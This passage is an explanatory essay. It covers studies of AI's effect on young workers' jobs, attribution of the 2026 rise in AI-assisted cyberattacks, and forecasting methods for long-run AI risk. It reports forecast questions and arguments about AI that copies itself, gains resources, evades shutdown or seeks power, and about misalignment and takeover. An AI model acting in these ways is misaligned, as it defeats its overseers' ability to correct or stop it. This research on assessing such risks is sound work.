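Economists have studied job loss more thoroughly than any other possible harm from AI, mostly by comparing groups over time. Forecasts of AI's economic effects differ widely. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, while the economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 0.07 percentage points to annual productivity growth over ten years. Unemployment among recent US graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford.

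The best-known evidence is from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), whose *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* reported a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. In August 2026 they published a revision under the same title, with data up to June (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). They use payroll records from ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of firms, and sort occupations into fifths by exposure to AI.

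Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with the other jobs (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). That gap was 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap, and employment across all ages in the most exposed fifth grew by about 4%. Firms were hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs, but were not dismissing them any faster than in other jobs.

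This measures AI's effect only if young people in exposed and unexposed jobs would have fared equally well without AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several reasons they might not have. They compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth and adjusted for other differences between occupations.

| Adjusted for | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 (percentage points) | Standard error |
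|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | 5.7 |

Interest rates began rising in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, so they were an obvious alternative explanation. Adjusting for them barely changes the result, but the adjustment may be too weak because its measure is based on episodes before 2020 and mainly reflects the production of goods. Excluding technology firms and computer occupations also makes little difference.

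Adjusting for education halves the gap, but more payroll data won't settle whether the adjusted figure is a better estimate of AI's effect. Graduates make up no more than 35% of workers in any of the least exposed fifth of occupations, so comparing exposed with unexposed jobs is largely comparing graduate with non-graduate work. If the pandemic damaged the skills of recent graduates, or demand for them fell for some other reason, the adjusted figure is better. But chatbots are best at the written-down knowledge that universities teach. If a degree is mostly a sign that AI can do the work, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect.

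The two groups also did not move in parallel before ChatGPT. The 2025 version of the study had found that exposure did not meaningfully predict young workers' employment in earlier years. The revision, which follows a set of firms back to 2018, found that exposed jobs gained about 13 percentage points on the least exposed early in the pandemic and then lost about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier gain, and the gap was back at its old level by November 2022. A simple return to normal would not explain the other 17 points, which came later.

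Two further results are hard to explain without AI. The fall is concentrated in occupations where people mostly have Anthropic's Claude model do a task for them, and is absent where they mostly use it to help with their own work. It is also steepest in the US states that use Claude most. Neither result comes from a randomised trial, and occupations and states differ in many other ways, but explanations based on interest rates or remote work give no particular reason to expect either result. In a summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the economists write about whether AI is the cause: "We cannot yet answer that question definitively."

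Official statistics show a weaker form of the same pattern. In the Census Bureau's large household survey, the gap between the most and least exposed jobs for young workers was 2.2 percentage points from 2022 to 2024, with a margin of error that includes zero. In the payroll data, the gap for the same years was 13.2 points. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services but disagree on education, health and public administration. L. C. Tucker's Census Bureau working paper, *You're (not) Hired* (2026), used employers' records and found that employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% in the most exposed industries over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release. Tucker attributes up to a quarter of the relative decline to monetary policy.

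In Tucker's data, hiring dropped immediately after ChatGPT came out. This counts slightly against the AI explanation, because few firms can have reorganised their work around a chatbot within a few months. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (2026) notes that in the payroll data, the decline that remains after allowing for each firm's overall growth becomes statistically detectable only in 2024. The studies therefore imply different starting dates for what should be a single effect.

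Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, dealt with the short record by applying today's exposure ratings to older downturns. They measured how far young workers in exposed industries fell behind, relative to other industries and to older workers. The recent gap is about 16%, compared with about 15% in the 2001 recession and its aftermath and about 18% in the 2008–09 recession, both of which came before generative AI chatbots.

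So a gap of this size can arise without AI. But in the earlier downturns exposed industries shed older workers too, while this time the number of older workers seems to have held up. The recent gap is also unusually large for a period outside a recession. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* attributes the gap to a low rate of hiring across the economy, which hurts people looking for a first job more than people who already have one. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that a similar gap appears in jobs that need no degree and among workers aged 18 to 21.

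All these American studies infer AI's influence from the kind of job people do. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) asked workers whether they used it. Their survey, in late 2024, covered 25,000 Danish workers in 11 highly exposed occupations at 7,000 workplaces, and they linked the answers to government records of pay and hours. They then compared workplaces that encouraged chatbot use with workplaces that did not, before and after ChatGPT's release.

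Young workers' share of employment also fell in Denmark, by about 0.6 percentage points, but it fell just as much at workplaces that did not encourage chatbot use. At workplaces that did, the estimates rule out an effect larger than a third of a point. Since 43% of workplaces encouraged chatbot use, chatbots could explain at most about 0.14 points of the national fall, or under a quarter of it. The study also shows why a productivity trial is a poor guide to employment. Even workers who reported large time savings saw no change in pay or hours, and 85% of users said they spent the time saved on other tasks.

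This is the strongest evidence against the AI explanation because it compares firms by what they did, but its records stop in December 2024, before models could complete long pieces of work unaided. A firm that never encouraged chatbots may also have stopped hiring juniors because its managers expected AI to replace them, or because its customers were using AI instead of buying its services. In either case, comparing it with an adopting firm would hide AI's effect on hiring. Meng and Chen also cite an American study that found slower junior hiring at firms that had adopted AI, although it identified those firms from their job advertisements.

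The newest figure is the largest and the least informative about causes. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, a labour research group, and the organisation RAISE US published *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). It reported that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if the 2005 to 2019 trend had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by around 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Like the payroll study, the report attributes the shortfall to firms having stopped hiring. It found that in industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3% to 8% below its recent average.

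The report estimates white-collar employment in a world without AI by extending a fifteen-year trend for nearly seven more years. If employment would have grown about 0.7 percentage points a year more slowly than that trend from 2019 onwards even without AI, the whole shortfall of 1.5 million would disappear. The report mentions two possible reasons for slower growth, higher interest rates and the unwinding of pandemic over-hiring. It shows that white-collar hiring changed, but leaves it to studies with a comparison group to identify the cause.

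Asking employers is not a reliable way to tell whether AI caused layoffs. The Brookings review points out that a chief executive can take more pride in blaming AI than in admitting to having hired too many people after the pandemic.

AI has probably reduced hiring of young people in some exposed American jobs. It is hard to explain otherwise why the decline is concentrated in tasks that people hand over to AI, and why the gap widened long after interest rates peaked. It is less clear how much of the 19% AI caused. A forecasting question asking whether AI had cut young workers' employment by at least 10% would have no agreed answer today, even though economists have had four years and millions of payroll records to work with.

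### Cyberattacks in the autumn of 2026

Breaches are more common than recessions, and their recent rise is far larger than any change in the employment data. Nippon.com reported in *Double Trouble* (November 2026) that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. Many people suspect that AI was involved in a large share of these breaches.

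Applying the formulas for heatwaves to these figures assumes that AI caused the whole increase in reports. At 200 a month, 16 days would have brought about 107 reports. Dividing 830 by 107 gives a ratio of 7.8, and the fraction of attributable risk is 1 − 107/830, or 0.87. (This is a ratio of rates, since the probability of at least one breach somewhere in Japan is practically 1 in any month.) On that assumption, AI made breaches about eight times as common and caused 87% of them.

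The ratio and the fraction both compare October with spring 2026, when attackers already had capable models, so AI may have caused some of the spring's breaches too. If 40% of those breaches would not have happened without AI, the baseline for 16 days drops from 107 to 64. With nothing else changed, the ratio rises to 13 and the fraction to 0.92.

Other changes between spring and October could instead lower the estimate. A single flaw in widely used software, or a break-in at one supplier, can lead hundreds of customers to file reports. Companies may also have looked harder for breaches once attacks were in the news. Suppose 400 of October's reports came from one such flaw, which attackers would have exploited by hand anyway. The baseline is then 507, the ratio is 1.6 and the fraction is 0.39. We can't tell from the count of 830 reports which baseline is right. The sixteen days are also a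 poor sample, because people noticed them for being so bad.

On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, November 2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to better ones. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all those it had seen.

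A human attacker with enough time may have been able to carry out many of the individual attacks. In that case, AI's contribution was to save time, and an investigator could find traces of an AI agent in a breach that would have happened anyway a month later. AI and poor security can also both be necessary for the same breach, so the fractions of breaches attributable to different causes don't have to add up to 100%. A fair calculation could attribute 80% of breaches to AI and 95% to poor security.

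A better estimate would combine methods. Investigators could examine a random sample of the reports for signs of AI agents, such as commands arriving faster than a person can type. To estimate how many of those breaches would have happened without AI, researchers could rebuild the victims' networks and randomly assign attackers to work with or without it. If 60% of the sampled breaches showed signs of AI agents, and a third of those would have succeeded without AI in the same period, AI would have caused 40% of the sampled breaches. Researchers could check the estimate by comparing how the kinds of attack that AI helps with changed after September with how other kinds changed. These methods are feasible but would cost far more than dividing one month's count by another's.

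### A caused harm may still prove little

Suppose investigators did all that and everyone accepted the answer of 40%. Sceptics and people concerned about AI risk could both say they had expected it. Those who regard AI as an ordinary technology expect criminals to use it, as they use email, and those who think AI will escape human control expect the same crimes before that happens. If both groups had given such a finding a 90% probability, the likelihood ratio would be 1, and the finding should not change anyone's view of long-run risk.

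What an event shows about long-run risk also depends on how AI caused it. In the British agency's account, people chose the targets and AI followed their instructions, which is evidence about misuse but very little evidence about misalignment. Incidents in which models acted against their developers' intentions are more direct evidence about misalignment. Proof that chatbots had cut junior employment by the full 19% would support the view that AI will take over skilled work quickly, but LeCun and Yampolskiy could both accept it and still disagree about whether safety measures will keep up.

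In the earlier blackout example, uncertainty about the cause reduced the likelihood ratio from 3 to about 1.2. Perfect attribution would restore it only to 3, because the 3 came from a separate judgement about how probable such a blackout is if catastrophe is coming and if it isn't. Climate scientists could base that judgement on physics they had already tested, but anyone proposing an AI indicator has to ask people on both sides of the disagreement for those probabilities before the event.

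## How can an indicator's worth be measured before it resolves?

In the 2023 follow-up to the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked each participant for three probabilities for every candidate indicator. P(U) is the probability that the ultimate question resolves yes, meaning that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. P(C) is the probability that the indicator, or crux, resolves yes, and P(U|C) is the probability of catastrophe if it does.

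One sceptic, whom the researchers call Eve, put the risk of catastrophe at 3%. Eve gave a 15% chance that, before 2030, at least half of the ten costliest cyberattacks would rely on AI and a security breach would kill or injure at least 100 people. If both happened, Eve would still put the risk at 3%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, a public copy of the study's data and code, gives this answer as an example of an indicator with no value, because even events this serious would not change Eve's estimate of the long-run risk.

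### Value of information

Value of information (VOI) is how much a person expects an indicator's outcome to change their forecast. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, measure the change with a logarithmic score, a standard way of grading forecasts. A forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to whatever happened. In base 10, a forecaster who gave it 100% scores 0, one who gave it 10% scores −1, and one who gave it 1% scores −2. VOI is the improvement in score on the ultimate question that a person expects from learning how the indicator resolved:

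VOI = P(C) × D(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U|not C), P(U))

D(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It gives the score a person expects to lose by forecasting q when the right probability is p.

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary forecaster, Alice, who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will show that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown, and in that case she would raise her estimate to 28%. Her other answers determine her estimate if it doesn't happen:

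P(U|not C) = (0.20 − 0.35 × 0.28) / 0.65 = 0.157

D(0.28, 0.20) = 0.28 log 1.4 + 0.72 log 0.9 = 0.00797

D(0.157, 0.20) = 0.157 log 0.785 + 0.843 log 1.054 = 0.00267

VOI = 0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00267 = 0.0045

We can interpret 0.0045 by comparing it with the value of a perfect oracle, which would tell Alice whether the catastrophe will happen. Without new information, she expects a score of 0.2 log 0.2 + 0.8 log 0.8, or −0.217. With the oracle she would score 0, so the oracle is worth 0.217 to her. The indicator is worth 2.1% of that, a figure Rosenberg and colleagues call the percentage of maximum.

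The figure of 0.217 is also the entropy of U, a measure of Alice's uncertainty. Her entropy becomes 0.2575 if the indicator resolves yes and 0.1887 if it resolves no. The average, weighted by her probabilities for the two outcomes, is 0.2128, which is 0.0045 below her initial 0.2173. This average fall in entropy is the mutual information of C and U, and it always equals the VOI. The percentage of maximum is therefore the share of a person's uncertainty about catastrophe that they expect the indicator to remove.

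*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) interprets the score in the same way, but one of its footnotes equates the divergence for a "yes" with the fall in entropy after a "yes". The two are equal only on average over both outcomes. If AI does learn to avoid shutdown, Alice's forecast moves from 20% to 28%, which is closer to an even bet, so her uncertainty rises even though she has learned something.

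### Why logarithms

The usual alternative is the Brier score, which is based on squared error and runs from 0 (best) to 2 in its common two-outcome form. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends logarithmic scoring for existential risk because the Brier score barely distinguishes between small probabilities. Suppose one person gave a catastrophe a 0.1% chance, another gave it 0.0001%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 1.996 and 2.000, although the second person thought the event a thousand times less likely. Their logarithmic scores are −3 and −6. Someone who gave it a 0% chance would score minus infinity.

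Rosenberg and colleagues add that a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. By squared error, the second change is 900 times as large as the first, and even by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which uses logarithms, it is about nine times as large. The first ranks higher only when each divergence is divided by its maximum, the value a perfect oracle would offer that person. The first change is then worth 4.9% of the maximum and the second 0.8%.

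The maximum VOI, that of an oracle, is 0.244 for someone at 25% but only 0.0034 for someone at 0.1%, who is already almost sure of the answer. Raw VOI therefore makes nearly every indicator look more useful to the concerned group. Expressing VOI as a percentage of the maximum corrects for this, but doesn't show how little a very confident person expects to learn from anything.

### Nobody can expect to be persuaded

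Alice's two possible future forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, average to her present one: 0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% = 20%. The same holds for anyone whose probabilities are consistent. If Alice expected her forecast to average 25% after seeing the evidence, she would already have a reason to forecast 25%.

This limits the chance a sceptic can give to a large rise in their own forecast. Suppose someone is at 0.1% and gives a chance q to an outcome that would move them to 1% or more. That outcome contributes at least q × 1% to their present forecast, so q can't exceed 10%. It reaches 10% only if every other outcome would take them to zero. The limit is tighter for more confident sceptics. McCaslin and colleagues describe an imaginary forecaster at one in a million, who can give at most a one-in-a-thousand chance to ever reaching 0.1%.

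The median sceptic in 2023 put the risk of catastrophe at 0.12%, and so can give at most a 0.6% chance to ever reaching the concerned group's 20%. Such a move requires the likelihood ratio of about 200 mentioned earlier. Even an event that is certain to precede a catastrophe would provide that ratio only if it had no more than about a 0.5% chance of happening when no catastrophe follows. A sceptic who expects to learn little by 2030 may still be open-minded, because the arithmetic rules out a large expected change.

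The limit is much looser for downward updates. Someone who puts the risk at 20% could consistently give up to an 80% chance to an outcome that would lower their estimate to 0.12%. But the indicator would have to track something that almost every path to catastrophe passes through before the indicator resolves. Few people who expect a catastrophe some time before 2100 think that all the paths to it will be visible by 2030.

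These limits apply only to how much people expect to learn themselves. Suppose a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% thinks there is a 1% chance of a finding that would raise her estimate to 1%. Its VOI for her is 0.00006. An opponent who puts the chance of the finding at 25% would expect her to learn about 24 times as much. Rosenberg and colleagues also calculate this second kind of figure, combining one group's P(C) with the other group's updates, and point out that a large difference between the two figures is an opportunity for a bet.

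### Red flags and green flags

An event's VOI depends on both how likely it is and how much it would change a forecast, so a shocking but improbable event can have a low VOI. Karger and colleagues (2022) give the example of a Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo. It would dramatically raise the risk of nuclear extinction, but they put its chance below one in 100,000. Naval skirmishes in the South China Sea that kill a few people would barely raise the risk, but have perhaps a 1–10% chance of happening.

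We can compare the two using invented forecasts. Suppose someone puts the risk of nuclear extinction at 1%, and would raise it to 50% after the attack on Tokyo and to 1.5% after a skirmish. If the attack has a one-in-100,000 chance of happening and a skirmish has a 10% chance, the skirmish has nearly eight times the attack's VOI, but still only about 0.2% of the maximum.

Rosenberg and colleagues call an event a "red flag" if it would greatly raise someone's estimate of the risk, however unlikely they think the event is, and a "green flag" if it would greatly lower that estimate. For the median sceptic, one red flag was a pair of AI-caused disasters by 2030, the second much larger than the first. This would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1.3%, but they gave it only about a 0.2% chance. For the median concerned participant, one green flag was a theoretical solution to misalignment that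 most people who had studied it carefully thought would work. This would lower their estimate from 25% to 2%, and they gave it a 5% chance.

A government drawing up emergency plans should care about red flags, since it can decide in advance what to do if one occurs. But they are a poor basis for a research programme meant to narrow a disagreement by 2030, because probably none will occur by then. Even when McCaslin and colleagues asked experts for events that were at least 10% likely, the experts tended to propose dramatic, improbable ones. The researchers sometimes loosened the wording afterwards to make an event more likely.

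### Closing the gap or widening it

An indicator can teach two people a lot and leave them as far apart as before. Value of discrimination (VOD) is how much two people's disagreement should shrink, on average, once they learn the outcome. Rosenberg and colleagues measure the disagreement between forecasts a and b by adding the two divergences, D(a, b) + D(b, a). The sum simplifies to the difference between the probabilities multiplied by the difference between the logarithms of their odds:

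disagreement = (a − b) × (log odds of a − log odds of b)

VOD = disagreement now − [P(C) × disagreement if C + P(not C) × disagreement if not C]

Since the two people usually differ about P(C), the researchers use a compromise. They multiply the two people's odds for the indicator, take the square root, and turn the result back into a probability.

If VOD is positive, the indicator is a convergent crux. In one of the institute's examples, Alice puts the risk of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both would say 90% if AI caused "transformative" economic growth by 2030. If it didn't, Alice would say about 0.1% and Bob about 0.7%. Nearly all their disagreement is about whether the growth will happen. Alice gives it a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. Their disagreement is 0.71 now. It would fall to zero if the growth happened and to 0.005 if it didn't, so the VOD is 99.3% of its maximum.

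In the institute's other example, Alice is 99% sure that artificial general intelligence will arrive, and she puts the risk of doom at 60% whether it does or not. Bob gives its arrival a 1% chance. He puts the risk of doom at 60% if it arrives and 0.4% if it doesn't, so his overall forecast of doom is 1%. Their disagreement is 1.28 now. It would fall to zero if the technology arrived and rise to about 1.53 if it didn't. The compromise between their 99% and 1% chances of arrival is 50%, which gives a VOD of about 0.52, or 40% of the present disagreement.

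Neither Alice nor Bob believes the 50% probability, though. With Bob's own probability, the VOD is −0.23, so he expects the indicator to increase their disagreement, while Alice expects almost complete agreement. Whether the indicator counts as convergent therefore depends on a probability that both think is badly wrong.

An indicator with a negative VOD is a divergent crux. Suppose two people put long-run AI risk at 20% and 1%, and both give a 50% chance to a strict new AI law. The more worried person would take the law as a sign of how bad things had become, and would move to 30% if it passed and 10% if it didn't. The other would find the law reassuring, and would move to 0.5% if it passed and 1.5% if it didn't. Both would learn something, but their disagreement, as VOD measures it, should grow by about a fifth on average.

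The earlier blackout example is very slightly convergent for the median sceptic and the median concerned participant. A blackout would widen the gap between them, but if there is no blackout, which is much more likely, the concerned participant's estimate falls from 20% to about 16% and the sceptic's hardly moves. The VOD is about 3% of the initial disagreement.

Before the institute used VOD, Karger and colleagues had proposed a measure for whole groups of forecasters in their 2022 paper. For an indicator A and a long-run outcome X, it is:

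Evidence Ratio = |mean P(X|A) − mean P(X|not A)| / (ε + average spread of forecasts in the two cases)

The spread is the standard deviation of people's forecasts, and ε is a small constant. With a good indicator, the average forecast differs sharply between the two cases, and people agree with each other within each case. In the paper's illustration, forecasters give a 45% chance of global growth above 15% a year by 2045 if AI passes a demanding programming test by 2030, and 10% if it doesn't. They give 15% whether or not the Boston Red Sox win the 2030 World Series, so that indicator has a ratio of about zero. The formula doesn't include P(A), the probability that the indicator occurs. An attack on Tokyo could therefore get an excellent Evidence Ratio even though it will almost certainly not happen, so the indicator's probability needs a separate check.

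### What the scores leave out

Adding the scores of separate indicators doesn't always give their combined worth. If Alice had a second indicator that always resolved the same way as her first, each would be worth 2.1% of the maximum, and the two together would still be worth only 2.1%. Karger and colleagues' 2022 paper therefore recommends indicators that correlate strongly with the long-run outcome and weakly with each other. Sometimes a pair is worth more than its two scores added together, as when a dangerous capability matters only if safety work has also stalled.

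To measure how much of a disagreement several indicators together would remove, researchers have to ask forecasters about combinations of outcomes, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Four yes-or-no indicators have 16 possible combinations and ten have 1,024. For each one, forecasters must estimate how likely it is and how likely catastrophe would be if it occurred. McCaslin and colleagues tried this with sets of four. Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask for joint forecasts, so nobody can add up their scores to find how much of the disagreement all the indicators together would remove.

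Very small probabilities are also unreliable, and VOI is sensitive to them. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk at 0.1%, gives an indicator a 5% chance of occurring, and would raise her estimate to 0.2% if it did. If she would raise it to 0.4% instead, the VOI would be nearly seven times as high, yet few people can tell 0.2% from 0.4% by feel. Karger and colleagues note in the 2022 paper that people tend to ignore tiny probabilities until asked about them, and then give them too much weight. Asking for a forecast can therefore change it.

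Small inconsistencies in a forecaster's answers also cause problems. Suppose someone puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1%, gives an indicator a 20% chance of happening, and says they would raise their forecast to 1% if it did. The probability of both the indicator and catastrophe happening would then be 0.2%, twice their overall forecast, so their probability of catastrophe without the indicator would have to be negative. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that last probability from the other three answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's software for calculating the scores, *voivod*, has a separate function for studies that ask for it directly, which at least lets researchers see when someone's answers are inconsistent.

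A low estimate may also reflect too much trust in an argument. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) argue that when an expert calculates a tiny probability of disaster, the figure holds only if the expert's reasoning is sound, and the chance of a flaw may be far larger than the figure itself. Their test case was the Large Hadron Collider. Suppose a sceptic calculates a risk of 0.1% but thinks her reasoning has a 2% chance of being wrong, in which case she would put the risk at 10%. Her overall estimate should be about 0.3%. The highest probability she can consistently give to her estimate ever passing 1% also triples, from 10% to 30%, so doubting her own argument makes her easier to persuade.

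VOI depends entirely on the forecaster's own beliefs. Someone who trusts horoscopes will give them a high VOI, and someone completely certain that AI is harmless will give every indicator a VOI of zero. A forecaster who wrongly thinks an event is almost impossible will also undervalue the question of whether it will happen. VOI also doesn't depend on when the indicator resolves, provided the forecasts are the same. Alice's indicator would have a VOI of 0.0045 whether it resolved next year or on the last day of 2030, although the earlier answer would leave much more time to act.

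## Which near-term indicators did the two sides say would change their minds?

In the 2023 follow-up, the two groups of eleven spent eight weeks in April and May looking together for events that might happen by 2030 and would change their minds about long-run AI risk. When Rosenberg and colleagues published the results in March 2024, they knew of no earlier project that had scored questions about AI in this way.

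The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two subject experts, all of whom had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the earlier tournament. For the concerned group, the organisers chose AI safety researchers and well-informed generalists they expected to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, recommended many of them. The ultimate question was whether AI would cause human extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. An AI takeover that left billions of people alive and the economy running would not count.

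Pairs of opponents held about 35 one-hour video calls, in which they summarised each other's views and then proposed cruxes. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas. The organisers turned the most promising into 33 questions that took about ten minutes each, and also asked four longer questions that took about an hour.

Over the eight weeks, the sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the concerned group lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six cited the prospect of regulation or how seriously people had begun to take AI in the months after OpenAI released GPT-4.

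### What each side believed

The sceptics thought many things would have to go wrong for everyone to die before 2100. Somebody would have to build an AI far more capable than people, the AI would have to acquire a reason to kill them, people would have to fail to stop it, and it would have to reach even those in remote places. Several sceptics expected new technology to spread slowly, and thought a dangerous AI would need advanced robots as well as intelligence. They gave little weight to untested theories. One compared the concerned group's scenarios to the fears about Y2K, the date bug that was supposed to crash the world's computers in 2000.

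The concerned group thought that many things would have to go right. In their view, nobody knew how to make a very capable AI want what its developers intended, progress was fast, and competition gave companies reasons to be careless. They also thought the past was a poor guide to something this new, but when they looked for a precedent, they cited the species that died out after humans arrived.

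One concerned participant, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Teshi, named the two ways of reasoning "default-success" and "default-failure". Sceptics multiply the probabilities of the steps that lead to extinction, while the concerned group multiply the probabilities of the steps that lead to survival. To illustrate with invented numbers, if extinction takes five steps with a 25% chance each, the risk is about 0.1%. If survival takes three steps with a 93% chance each, the risk is about 20%. These results are roughly the two groups' medians, although no single step in either calculation looks extreme.

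The two sides also argued about what an advanced AI would want. The concerned group relied on instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives an agent reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. The sceptics replied that few of the possible goals require killing people, and that deception and violence have serious drawbacks for the AI. Eve, the sceptic whose mind no cyberattack would change, cited an argument that engineers set limited goals, such as making plenty of paperclips on a fixed budget, so the machine gains nothing by seizing the world. Wesley, on the concerned side, answered that mathematical results on power-seeking also apply to agents with limited goals. He added that the worry was whether an AI would care what people meant, since a capable one would certainly understand it.

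Participants could list most of each other's arguments. But a reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the results noticed that the sceptics' summary of the concerned case omitted the first argument on the concerned group's own list, which was that survival requires many things to go right. If Teshi was right about the two ways of reasoning, that was the argument that mattered most.

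### What each side wanted to see

The table shows the median answers to eight of the questions, with the concerned group's first and the sceptics' second. For comparison, their starting medians were 25% and 0.1%. Each figure is a separate median, so no row shows a single person's answers.

| Event by 2030 | Chance that it happens | Risk of catastrophe if it does | Risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
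| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% | 22.8% / 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own risk estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.1% | 32.4% / 0.1% |
| A theoretical solution to misalignment that most people who have studied it accept | 5% / 5% | 2% / 0.1% | 23.8% / 0.1% |
| Two major powers formally at war for at least a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 0.2% | 18.9% / 0.12% |
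| The median superforecaster puts the risk from AI at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 1% | 16.7% / 0.02% |
| Top superforecasters are 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% / 20% | 25% / 0.75% | 25% / 0.19% |
| AI, acting on its own, heavily influences a democratic election | 2% / 0.3% | 20% / 1% | 20.9% / 0.1% |
| US economic growth averages 4% a year or more | 25% / 10% | 25% / 0.1% | 25% / 0.1% |

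The concerned group mostly wanted to know whether anyone was making progress on alignment, the work of preventing misalignment. Four of their five most informative questions for 2030 were about alignment or about tests for dangerous behaviour, and the fifth was about war. A theoretical solution to alignment would almost end their worry, but it wouldn't change the median sceptic's mind at all. The sceptics wanted evidence of harm or of the means to cause it. Their most informative questions included the ones about lethal technology and an election, and one about whether a developer would have to shut down an expensive AI system after it had tried to gain power.

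For each group, the most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Learning what the five alignment researchers thought was worth 2.4% as much as a perfect oracle to the median concerned participant and nothing to the median sceptic. A change of mind among superforecasters was worth 1.15% to the sceptics and 0.43% to the concerned group. One sceptic, Gus, said the alignment researchers "seem to think very differently to me", so he saw little reason to follow them later if they couldn't persuade him now.

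Rosenberg and colleagues think participants were treating a change of mind as a sign that new evidence had emerged. That is reasonable, but the question is an unhelpful crux because nobody has said what the evidence would be. It would also probably push the groups further apart, because the researchers most likely won't halve their estimates, and the concerned group would then become more worried while the sceptics would not change their views. This question had the lowest value of discrimination of all, at −10% for the median pair of opponents.

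Economic growth and most technical milestones scored close to zero. Six questions were worth nothing to the median person on either side, including faster US growth, a law requiring tests before companies deploy AI, and AI systems writing both published review articles and popular apps. Several participants pointed out that the US economy had grown by about 4% a year in parts of the 1980s and 1990s. Both groups thought AI would probably be writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code by 2030 (65% and 70%), and the sceptics thought AI more likely than the concerned group did to solve one of a list of famous open problems in mathematics (20% against 10%). Both events were worth less than 0.5% as much as an oracle to the median concerned participant. Neither would have moved the median sceptic, since people who expect powerful AI and don't fear it have no reason to be alarmed when it arrives.

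The same problem arose with a much larger economic change. One of the longer-term questions was whether world output would exceed its previous peak by 15% in a single year by 2070. The concerned group gave this a 43% chance and the sceptics 2%, and every concerned participant gave it a higher chance than any sceptic did. It was also the concerned group's most informative question overall, worth 9% of an oracle, but five of them would become more worried if it happened and six would become less worried. Vincent would put the risk at 60%, because AI that can transform an economy is probably also able to destroy a civilisation. Stella would put it at 1%, because the question excluded output from AI outside human control, so growth on that scale would show that people had learned to control very powerful systems.

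With eleven people on each side, chance had a large effect on these rankings. Rosenberg and colleagues drew repeated random samples from their participants to see how often the order changed. The concerned group's top two questions, about 15% growth and the alignment researchers, nearly always stayed near the top. For the sceptics, only the question about superforecasters stood out at all, and it ranked above each of the others in about three-quarters of the samples. The order of most of the other questions was largely due to chance.

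### The best shared indicator

The question most likely to bring opponents together was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Counting both the quick and the longer version, this question was the best shared crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant.

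Rosenberg and colleagues describe the median pair, Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2% and Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If evaluators found the abilities, Blake's estimate would barely change and Yael's would rise to 30.5%, widening the gap to about 30 points. If they didn't, Yael's estimate would fall to 19.4%, narrowing the gap to about 19 points. Blake put the chance of such a finding at 15% and Yael put it at 31.5%, which the researchers combined into 22%.

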